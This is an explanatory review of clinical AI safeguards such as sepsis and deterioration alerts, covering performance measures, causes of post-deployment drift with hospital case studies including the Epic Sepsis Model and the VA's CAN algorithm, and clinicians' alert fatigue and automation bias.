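# Clinical AI safeguards after deployment: why they drift, how drift is detected, and how they are recalibrated

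## How a clinical AI safeguard works and how its value is measured

A clinical AI safeguard is software that checks patients' care and warns staff of danger, or a check that a hospital places around such software. The most common safeguards look for sepsis, a response to infection that damages the patient's own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs of sepsis resemble those of many milder illnesses. Hundreds of US hospitals therefore run a program that recomputes each patient's risk every few minutes and alerts a nurse or doctor when the risk is high. Similar programs predict deterioration (an unplanned move to intensive care or a death on the ward), and others check a clinician's orders or treatment plan for errors.

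Developers and hospitals test these tools on a particular group of patients at a particular time. After a tool goes live, the patients, laboratory routines, treatments and staff reactions keep changing. This change is called drift, and it can make the old test results a poor guide to the tool's current value. Hospitals can adjust a drifting tool, but nearly every adjustment changes both how many cases it catches and how much work it creates.

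Some clinical AI safeguards, such as sepsis alerts and error checkers, protect against failures in patient care. When one of them fails, a patient may go untreated for hours. Others, such as human review of an AI system's output or a warning that the system is unsure, protect against the AI's own errors, and when they fail, a wrong output enters care unchecked. Some products contain both kinds. COMPOSER, a deep-learning sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, compares each new patient with the cases it was trained on. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues designed it to label unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" and make no prediction for them (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, 2021). This removes many false alarms, but the model also gives no warning for an indeterminate patient who does have sepsis.

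### From patient record to outcome

A clinical AI safeguard works through a chain of seven steps, any of which can change while the software stays the same.

| Step | What happens in a sepsis alert | What can change around the same software |
|---|---|---|
| Record data | Staff and devices enter vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and diagnoses | Nurses draw blood later; a laboratory replaces a test |
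| Score | The model turns the data into a number | The same number comes to mean a higher or lower real risk |
| Threshold | A score above a set value triggers an alert | The hospital resets the value, or keeps it while its patients change |
| Delivery | A pop-up, list or page reaches a clinician | The alert goes to a different role or a busier shift |
| Response | The clinician assesses the patient, or overrides the alert | Staff come to trust alerts less, or too much |
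| Treatment | The patient gets antibiotics, fluids or closer observation | A new protocol starts treatment earlier for everyone |
| Outcome | The record shows sepsis, recovery or death | The hospital changes how it defines or codes sepsis |

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) follows this chain unusually fully, from the COMPOSER model's alerts to patient survival in two emergency departments. The alerts went to nurses, who open patients' charts more often than doctors do. There were about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses closed only 5.9% of alerts without acknowledging them, and in over half of their acknowledgements they chose to notify a doctor immediately. Patients whose nurse notified a doctor received antibiotics sooner, but this may be because nurses notified doctors about the patients who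 looked most ill.

Over the five months with the alert, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% projected from the earlier period. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the study had no randomised comparison group and only one of the two hospitals showed a significant fall in deaths. The team also did not assess how the alert affected patients without sepsis, who may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

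A safeguard can also fail when staff don't act on its alerts. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert at two Duke University hospitals that used the National Early Warning Score, a simple points system based on vital signs. The alert fired 175,357 times in a year, sometimes more than 100 times in a day for one patient. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts, and the hospitals saw no effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. The review also lists a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic and which staff temporarily switched off.

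### Measuring cases caught and work created

Discrimination and calibration describe a model's scores before anyone has chosen a threshold. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who will have the event above those who will not. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the event.

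A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still estimate their risks badly. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, although even the patients in most danger would then appear safe. They add that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. Usefulness depends on how the harm of a missed case compares with the harm of a false alarm, which measures such as net benefit take into account.

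With a threshold in place, four further measures apply:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event for whom the safeguard issues an alert.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the event for whom it stays silent.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that concern a patient who has, or will have, the event.
- Number needed to evaluate (NNE) is the number of alerts a clinician must assess to find one true case. It equals 1/PPV.

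PPV depends on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the event, as well as on the model:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 admissions, the event occurs in 5% of them, and the safeguard has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 400 | 100 | 500 |
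| No event | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The PPV is 400/1,350, or 29.6%, and the NNE is 3.4. Most alerts are false even though the model correctly classifies 90% of the patients without the event, because those patients far outnumber the patients with it. If prevalence fell to 2% and nothing else changed, there would be 160 true alerts and 980 false ones. The PPV would drop to 14% and the NNE would roughly double, to 7.1.

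Alert burden is the number of alerts, and the time they take, per clinician or per patient-day. This example would produce 1,350 alerts if each patient triggered at most one, but many models issue a new score every 15 minutes and can alert repeatedly for the same patient.

An override is a clinician's decision to dismiss an alert or not to follow it, and it may be right or wrong. In the example, a clinician with perfect judgement would act on every true alert and dismiss every false one, and so would override 70% of all alerts. The 86% override rate at Duke is evidence that the alerts took up a great deal of nurses' attention for little use, but we can't tell from that rate alone whether nurses missed anything.

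### The Epic Sepsis Model: a developer's figures and a hospital's

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known example of a gap between a developer's figures and a hospital's own. Epic Systems, a large vendor of electronic health records, released the model in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. The model generated alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). It caught the other 843, which gives a PPV of 12% and an NNE of about 8.

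Even that overstates the help, because doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients the model caught. Only 183 of the alerts were for patients with sepsis who had not received them, so a prompt could have sped up treatment in about one of every 38 flagged hospitalisations.

Part of the gap came from the labels, the recorded outcomes used to judge predictions. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but rested on a definition he considered imprecise. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

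The first version of the model counted antibiotic orders among its inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis, even though the score was supposed to prompt that suspicion. When Michigan researchers later restricted the test to data from before any treatment or medical test, the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

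Results elsewhere also varied. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled tests of the first version and found an AUROC of 0.65. Across the nine hospitals of one network, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. However, Epic's Deterioration Index performed nearly as well as the company reported, with an AUROC of 0.79 in outside tests compared with 0.80 in Epic's own figures.

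#### What the revised version has shown

Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different type of model and can be tuned on a hospital's own past patients. In 2025, Currey and Tarabichi tested it in the emergency department of a safety-net hospital and found an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.77 for the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, including Michigan. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham in silent mode, which logged its scores without showing them to clinicians. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026,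 preprint) tested the version without local tuning at Tufts Medicine. The table counts each hospital stay once and calculates NNE as 1/PPV.

| Version and place | Stays with sepsis | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV | NNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, Michigan, 2018–19 | 6.6% | 0.63 | 33% | 12% | 8 |
| Second, Michigan, 2024–25 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 60% | 13% | 8 |
| Second, three other systems | 1.8–6.4% | 0.85–0.92 | 60% | 20–26% | 4–5 |
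| Second, Mass General Brigham | 2.9% | 0.89 | 82% | 11% | 9 |
| Second, Tufts, no local tuning | 3.3% | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% | 7 |

The second version is better. At Michigan it caught a far larger share of cases for about the same work per case, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. The four-system study compared both versions on the same patients. With sensitivity fixed at 60%, PPV ranged from 7% to 14% for the first version and from 13% to 26% for the second. A hospital can use such an improvement to catch more cases or to reduce false alerts. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

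The figures in the table probably overstate how well the tool performs in daily use. The four-system study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model has no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower sensitivity there to about 42%. The study's definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, so sepsis that nobody recognised was not counted as a miss.

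Counting each stay once also overstates a tool's usefulness, because clinicians respond to individual alerts, and an alert two days too early is of little help. When Tuttle and colleagues scored each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the PPV from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The four-system study found a smaller fall in AUROC on a similar test, but its NNE for sepsis within 12 hours was 21 to 35.

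Measured performance also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found the highest AUROC, 0.94, under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, and 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition common in research. PPV was lower under the quality-reporting definition, 6.8% against 11.4%, because that definition counted fewer than half as many cases. They also found calibration relatively poor, so a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. In the four-system study, the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so one hospital's threshold is a poor guide to another's.

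#### Failure to transfer and drift

The 2021 result was a failure to transfer to a new site, though it is often cited as a warning about drift. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the first version on data from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Michigan differed from them in place, period and definition of sepsis. Nobody had published an earlier measurement at Michigan that could be used to show a decline. Differences in performance across hospitals suggest that place mattered a great deal. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions.

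Testing and tuning a model on local patients before it goes live can address failure to transfer, but it doesn't prevent drift. A hospital can detect drift only by measuring the same safeguard repeatedly in the same place. Dutta and colleagues did this weekly from March to August 2024 and detected no decline, but their study covered only five and a half months, and hospitals may keep such a tool for years.

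## Why a model's predictions become less accurate

A prediction model is a formula fitted to data from patients in a particular period. Drift begins when conditions at the hospital no longer match those the formula describes. Drift has four main causes, which tend to worsen different measures of performance first.

| Cause | What changes | What stays the same | Usually damaged first |
|---|---|---|---|
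| Changed patient mix (covariate shift) | How common each pattern of signs is | The risk that goes with each pattern | Number of alerts |
| Changed event rate (label shift) | How many patients have the event | How patients with and without the event look | Calibration and PPV |
| Changed relation between signs and outcome (concept drift) | The risk that goes with a pattern of signs | Often the patients themselves | Calibration, then discrimination |
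| Changed data systems | The values that reach the model | The patients and their real risks | Number of alerts or discrimination, often overnight |

The causes often act together. The COVID-19 pandemic changed patients, event rates, treatments and record-keeping within weeks, so studies of that period show large effects but can rarely attribute them to a single cause.

### A changed patient mix

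In covariate shift, the mix of patients a hospital treats changes, but patients with the same signs still face the same risk. If x is the signs in the record and y is the event, then p(x) changes while p(y | x), the risk for a given set of signs, does not. A model that had learned those risks perfectly would stay well calibrated, though it would issue more alerts if the patients became sicker. Real models learn little about the kinds of patients who are rare in their training data, so their errors on these patients affect more people when such patients become more common.

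Discrimination can also fall. A patient with sepsis is easy to tell from a healthy person awaiting a knee operation. If the hospital cancels knee operations, only the harder comparisons remain, and the AUROC drops even though the formula would give each patient the same score as before.

Sepsis alerts rose 43% early in the pandemic because the mix of patients changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, with at most one per patient per day. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 case, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, and two weeks later the daily count had passed 1,500. Between the first two dates, the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The share rose partly because hospitals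 cancelled elective surgery, which removed low-risk patients. But removing patients can't increase the number of alerts, so the extra 410 a day must have come from sicker patients.

The study did not measure accuracy, and many of the new alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short. Many hospitals had also designed their response to these alerts for bacterial sepsis, and that response may not suit patients with a viral infection.

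Even when a change in the mix of patients reduces accuracy, the AUROC may not show it. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* tested models that predict death after surgery at a single hospital, where about 1% of patients died. When the pandemic changed which patients had operations, the balance between PPV and sensitivity worsened drastically, but the AUROC of some of the models hardly moved. The size of the effect is uncertain because the hospital had relatively few patients in the first wave. The problem is general, though, because when deaths are this rare, a model can have a high AUROC largely by identifying the many patients who are clearly at low risk.

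### A changed event rate

In label shift, the event becomes more or less common, but patients who have it look as they did before, and so do patients who don't. In symbols, p(y) changes and p(x | y) does not. Sensitivity and specificity then stay the same at every threshold, and so does the AUROC. PPV does not. If the event rate in the earlier example of 10,000 admissions halves, the results are as follows:

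| | Event rate 5% | Event rate 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the event | 500 | 250 |
| True alerts | 400 | 200 |
| False alerts | 950 | 975 |
| All alerts | 1,350 | 1,175 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 50 |
| PPV | 29.6% | 17.0% |
| NNE | 3.4 | 5.9 |

The number of cases halves, but the number of alerts falls by only 13%, because most alerts were already false. Clinicians therefore review about 74% more alerts for each case they find.

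The same example shows how calibration can fail while discrimination holds. It is easiest to follow in odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. When the event rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, every patient's real odds shrink by the same factor:

(0.025 / 0.975) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.49

Patients given a 20% risk by a previously well-calibrated model now have an actual risk of about 11%, and those given 50% have an actual risk of about 33%. Both predictions are much too high, but the second group is still at higher risk than the first, so the AUROC doesn't change.

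#### The CAN algorithm

The Veterans Health Administration (VA), which cares for US military veterans, uses an algorithm called Care Assessment Needs (CAN) to estimate each patient's risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. The VA trained version 2.5 on records from 2016 and began using it in January 2019. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied that version, unchanged, to about 5.5 million veterans each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared the scores with outcomes up to the following March. The sensitivities and positive predictive values (PPVs) in this table are calculated from the study's yearly counts at the VA's usual cut-off for high risk.

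| Scores from December | Event rate | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 48% | 18% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 48% | 19% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 47% | 18% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 50% | 16% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 48% | 14% |

The study found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. From 2016 to 2020, however, the share of flagged patients who had the predicted outcome (PPV) fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. This raised the number of flagged patients clinicians would need to evaluate to find one true case (NNE) from 5.5 to 7.0, and the algorithm wrongly flagged about 18,000 more veterans in a year. The AUROC, which measures how well the algorithm ranks patients by risk, stayed stable, but the predicted risks became inaccurate for the patients with the highest scores, whose predictions matter most for decisions.

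The lower event rate explains almost all of the fall in PPV. CAN scores are percentile ranks, and VA offices commonly treat the top 10% as high risk, so the share of patients flagged stays the same when hospitalisations and deaths become rarer. If sensitivity had stayed at its 2016 level, the lower event rate alone would have reduced PPV to 14.4%. Kolla and colleagues also attribute part of the drift to shifts in 19 inputs, most of them related to clinic visits, hospital stays, laboratory tests and vital signs. But the drift was just as large when they retrained the algorithm without those inputs, which gives that explanation little support.

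The study associates the decline mainly with the pandemic, but about two-thirds of the fall in PPV had already appeared in the scores of December 2019. Follow-up for those scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning to disrupt US hospitals, so something else probably lowered the recorded event rate first. The study mentions better data, new diagnostic criteria and shifts in patient mix as general reasons an event rate can change, but does not establish which of them applied here.

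The drift also affected a measure that several VA offices use to track care, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. That share stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020, but it didn't reflect a change among the high-risk veterans who had a visit. The proportion of them who were neither hospitalised nor dead within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%.

A falling event rate can have the same effect within a year. HealthExec's *COVID outcomes predictor suffers only slight sophomore slump* describes a model built at Harvard in 2020 to sort COVID-19 inpatients by risk. A year later, its overall accuracy had declined only slightly, except among younger patients, but its positive predictive values had fallen, which the researchers attributed to much lower rates of death and mechanical ventilation.

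### A changed relation between signs and outcome

In concept drift, p(y | x) changes, so a patient with the same signs now faces a different risk. The usual causes are a new treatment, better preventive care or a change in how doctors respond to those signs. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* lists these among the causes of poor calibration and gives EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery, as an example of a model that needed a newer version.

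When care improves, a model's calibration worsens because it overestimates risk, but its discrimination (how well it ranks patients by risk) worsens only if some patients benefit more than others. Suppose a model correctly gives patients with low blood pressure a 20% risk of death and patients with confusion a 12% risk. If better care halves both risks, the model overestimates both but still ranks the patients correctly. If a new protocol helps only the patients with low blood pressure and reduces their risk to 8%, the model overestimates their risk and also puts the two groups in the wrong order.

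The effect of a treatment change on a model's accuracy is hard to isolate, because treatment rarely changes on its own. *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* comes close. In that study, a model trained on COVID-19 patients up to October 2020 was used to predict deaths in November and December. It was worse at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived than a model trained and tested on all the months mixed together. Changes in treatment may have contributed, but so may changes in who caught the virus and who had a blood test.

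*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) has the longest follow-up in this group of studies. Davis, Lasko and colleagues used common regression and machine learning methods to build seven models of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that often begins in hospital. They built the models on admissions to VA hospitals across the country in 2003 and tested each one on the following nine years. All seven kept their discrimination throughout but lost calibration, because they increasingly overestimated risk.

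*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a Vanderbilt University thesis on the same work, links the overestimation to falling event rates, which would push every model in the same direction. But the models also diverged when the relation between signs and kidney injury changed. A plausible reason is that each method weights the signs differently, so a change in one sign's relation to kidney injury harms some models more than others. Random forests (which average many decision trees) and neural networks drifted less than regression models.

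The choice of modelling method also affects how much changes in patient mix harm a model's predictions. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018), in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, repeated the exercise with models that predict death within 30 days, built on admissions from 2006. According to the thesis, changes in patient mix affected the random forest, the neural network and a form of regression that limits the weight of each predictor less. No method fully prevented calibration drift.

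### Changes in data systems

A model receives only what the record system sends it. If a laboratory starts to report creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, a normal value of 1 arrives as 88. A model that expects the old unit will then treat healthy kidneys as failing ones. A new assay may shift results by a few per cent, which is harder to notice. A renamed record field may leave an input empty, and many models then fill in a typical value, so a dangerous result never affects the score. (The section on late and missing outcomes returns to this problem with a shift in laboratory values at Clalit, an Israeli health organisation.)

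These changes usually take effect on a single day, and they can harm discrimination immediately because they corrupt the information the model uses to rank patients. In MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive care records, Nestor and colleagues found that a change of electronic record system in 2008 coincided with sudden falls in the AUROC of models that predicted death (cited in Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023). A change of laboratory provider can do similar damage, according to KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money*.

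#### Missing blood tests at the University of Pennsylvania

Data can also change because patients and staff behave differently, even if the computer systems stay the same. The University of Pennsylvania Health System uses an algorithm that estimates the risk that a cancer outpatient will die within 180 days. When the estimated risk exceeds 10%, it prompts the doctor to talk with the patient about treatment preferences and the end of life. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, preprint) compared the algorithm's predictions before the pandemic with those from June to December 2020, using 237,336 appointments across two years.

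KFF Health News reported that the algorithm became seven percentage points worse at predicting who would die. The nearest figure in the preprint is a 6.8-point fall, from 35.0% to 28.2%, in the share of appointments that the algorithm classed as high-risk, which doesn't measure how well it predicted deaths. Its sensitivity fell much more. Before the pandemic the algorithm identified 58.8% of the patients who died within 180 days, and afterwards only 42.3%. Parikh told KFF Health News that the algorithm had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed.

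The patients' age, other illnesses and overall death rate had hardly changed, but many had stopped coming in for blood tests. The proportion of appointments with no recent laboratory results rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. In the later period, the algorithm gave those appointments an average predicted risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% where results were available. Before the pandemic, a test was often missing because a doctor had seen no need for one, but during the pandemic it could be missing because a sick patient had stayed at home.

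Missing tests probably explain only part of the fall in average predicted risk. If the average scores with and without laboratory results are held at their later values, the rise in untested appointments accounts for about 0.8 points of the 2.2-point fall that Parikh and colleagues found. They also point to the growth of video and telephone appointments, which had somewhat lower scores, and they could not rule out unrecorded changes in how ill the patients were.

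Standard performance measures might not have revealed the problem. The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports that calibration and overall discrimination "did not markedly decline". Both measures cover patients at every level of risk, but the prompts depend on which patients' predicted risk crosses 10%. A modest drop in scores can move many patients from just above that threshold to just below it.

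### Do changes in workflow matter more than changes in patients?

Kopanitsa (2026) argues in *Validation is not enough* that workflow is more closely tied to loss of accuracy than patient mix is. The study followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after they went live, during which the models and their thresholds stayed the same. It measured calibration by the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread as widely as the real risks. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated.

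| System | AUROC before launch | AUROC after month 6 | Slope before launch | Slope in first 6 months | Slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: risk estimated from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Calibration clearly weakened first in systems A and B, whose AUROC dropped by only 0.01 in the first six months. The pattern is less clear for system D, which had the smallest fall in calibration slope and the largest fall in AUROC.

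Kopanitsa then tested which monthly indicators changed with the calibration slope. Missing inputs had the strongest association with the slope in systems A and B, and a change in which inputs were available had the strongest in system D. Late data was also associated with the slope in three of the four systems. Changes in patient demographics had almost no association with it in any system. In the pooled analyses, the workflow indicators explained 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, while the population indicators explained 5% to 7%.

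This comparison can't show that workflow generally matters more than changes in the patients, because the patients barely changed. The event rate stayed between 8.7% and 9.1% in system A and varied by no more than 0.6 percentage points in any system. Changes this small can't explain much of a drop in accuracy. At the VA, however, the event rate fell by a fifth, which accounted for nearly all of the lost PPV.

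Each system supplied at most 24 monthly observations, and missing data and poor calibration both increased gradually, so they could be associated without one causing the other. The pooled model allowed for a trend over time, but the study did not connect the declines to dated events such as a new form or laboratory interface. The systems are anonymous, so the account is hard for outsiders to check. The study also did not model the effect of treatment prompted by the systems, which can make their predictions look wrong.

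The results support the narrower conclusion that missing and late inputs often accompany worsening calibration, as the Pennsylvania case suggests. Hospitals can see that inputs are missing or late immediately, long before they know which patients had the predicted event.

### Do all models decay?

Kopanitsa suggests that clinical AI systems may be inherently fragile after launch because the workflows around them keep changing. All four systems in that study got worse. However, the study excluded systems that hospitals had retrained or given new thresholds, and four systems from one organisation can't show how common decline is elsewhere.

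Other models have continued to perform well for years. The CAN algorithm was stable across the 2016, 2017 and 2018 scores. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) tested six models, for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, on records from up to four years after the training period. AUROC did not change significantly for any of them. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury, and the shift did not significantly reduce net benefit. The models also produced no surge of alerts during the pandemic, unlike the sepsis model in the 24 US hospitals.

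That evidence also has limits. Several of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a health software company, and the study ran the models on past records, not in live use. Only about 2% of patients had sepsis, and with so few cases, a real decline might not be statistically significant.

Some models may stay accurate partly because of their inputs. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* describes a lung cancer model that kept its calibration on later patients without adjustment, with an AUROC of 0.84. The model used only information available at diagnosis, which depends less than a ward alert's inputs on how often staff repeat blood tests or record a pulse. However, it is based on cancer registry data and is not in daily use.

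Models can lose one kind of accuracy while keeping another, and the loss is not always steady. The kidney injury models ranked patients well for nine years while their risk estimates became too high. At Pennsylvania the loss was sudden and partly reversed. By the end of 2020 the scores had begun to return to normal, presumably because patients had resumed routine care. Davis and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals update models when they drift rapidly, and not only once or twice a year.

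## How clinicians' responses to a safeguard change

A safeguard can become less useful even when its model stays as accurate as it was at deployment, because clinicians come to respond to its alerts differently. After many useless alerts, they may pay less attention to all of them (alert fatigue). They may accept a tool's output, or the absence of an alert, without adequate checking (automation bias). They may also get worse at doing the task without the tool, or learn from the alerts and start to act before one appears. Hospitals usually track these responses through the override rate, but opposite causes can produce the same rate.

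### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue starts when clinicians receive many alerts that don't help them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations. The first is overload, in which clinicians get more alerts than they have time to sort, so they dismiss useful ones along with the rest. The second is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert as they get used to it. A hospital would treat overload by sending fewer alerts, and desensitisation by retiring or redesigning old ones.

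The study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. They received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw did not affect acceptance. Acceptance of six newly launched reminders did not decline over time, which is evidence against desensitisation.

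These results favour overload, but low acceptance may also partly cause the high number of reminders. A reminder that a clinician ignores will probably appear again at the next visit, so clinicians who accept few reminders would see more of them, and more repeats. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more of their reminders, which doesn't fit overload at all.

Other research is divided. Ancker and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no relation between the number of alerts and the share overridden. They also cite a study of alerts prompting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, as would be expected if doctors were becoming desensitised. The evidence closest to deterioration alerts comes from *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of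 devices that track patients' vital signs. Of 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects, and in some of them staff ignored alarms or switched them off.

Alert fatigue shows up in the logs as a rising override rate, dismissals within a second or two, and slower responses to correct alerts. A fall in the event rate can also raise overrides, because it lowers PPV and clinicians are then right to dismiss a larger share of alerts. Poor timing is another possible cause. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for a different purpose. Some staff in that study felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them, so a hospital that only asks staff about alert fatigue could miss the problem.

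### Automation bias

Automation bias tends to start when a tool is usually right, checking it takes effort, and users trust it more than their own judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how people then act on a system's wrong advice and overlook problems that it fails to flag. When clinicians accept wrong advice, the logs show a low override rate and fast acceptance. Good alerts produce the same pattern, and so does software that lets clinicians accept with one click but requires a written reason for an override. When clinicians overlook a problem because the tool did not flag it, the alert log has no record of the error.

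Researchers can't tell from the logs whether clinicians would have caught an error without the tool, so the best evidence comes from experiments that deliberately supply wrong advice. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice given to a randomly chosen half of the physicians. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so such training doesn't remove the problem, but the trial had no untrained group for testing whether it helps.

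*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which 259 clinicians made treatment decisions for patients with acute respiratory failure. When they saw inaccurate AI predictions, they were significantly less accurate than when they decided alone. Both unnecessary treatment and failure to treat patients who needed it became more common.

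Withholding the inaccurate predictions restored much of the lost accuracy, but clinicians still undertreated patients who needed help. They may have taken the absence of a prediction as reassurance. The undertreatment appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI in practice before, so clinicians may learn with experience how to interpret a missing prediction. This matters for tools such as COMPOSER, the sepsis model that makes no prediction for unfamiliar patients.

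How often automation bias occurs depends heavily on the task and on how researchers count it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found that AI improved performance overall. Automation bias in its purest form, errors that participants would have been unlikely to make without the AI, occurred about 7% of the time. These errors were not more frequent under time pressure, but there were so few of them that the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Performance did fall further under time pressure than the time limit alone would explain.

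Reminding clinicians that a tool can be wrong seems to help. The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with deliberate errors in the advice for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating of each answer from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But half of the advice in the trial was wrong, far more than a hospital would accept from a tool in daily use, and people may find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare.

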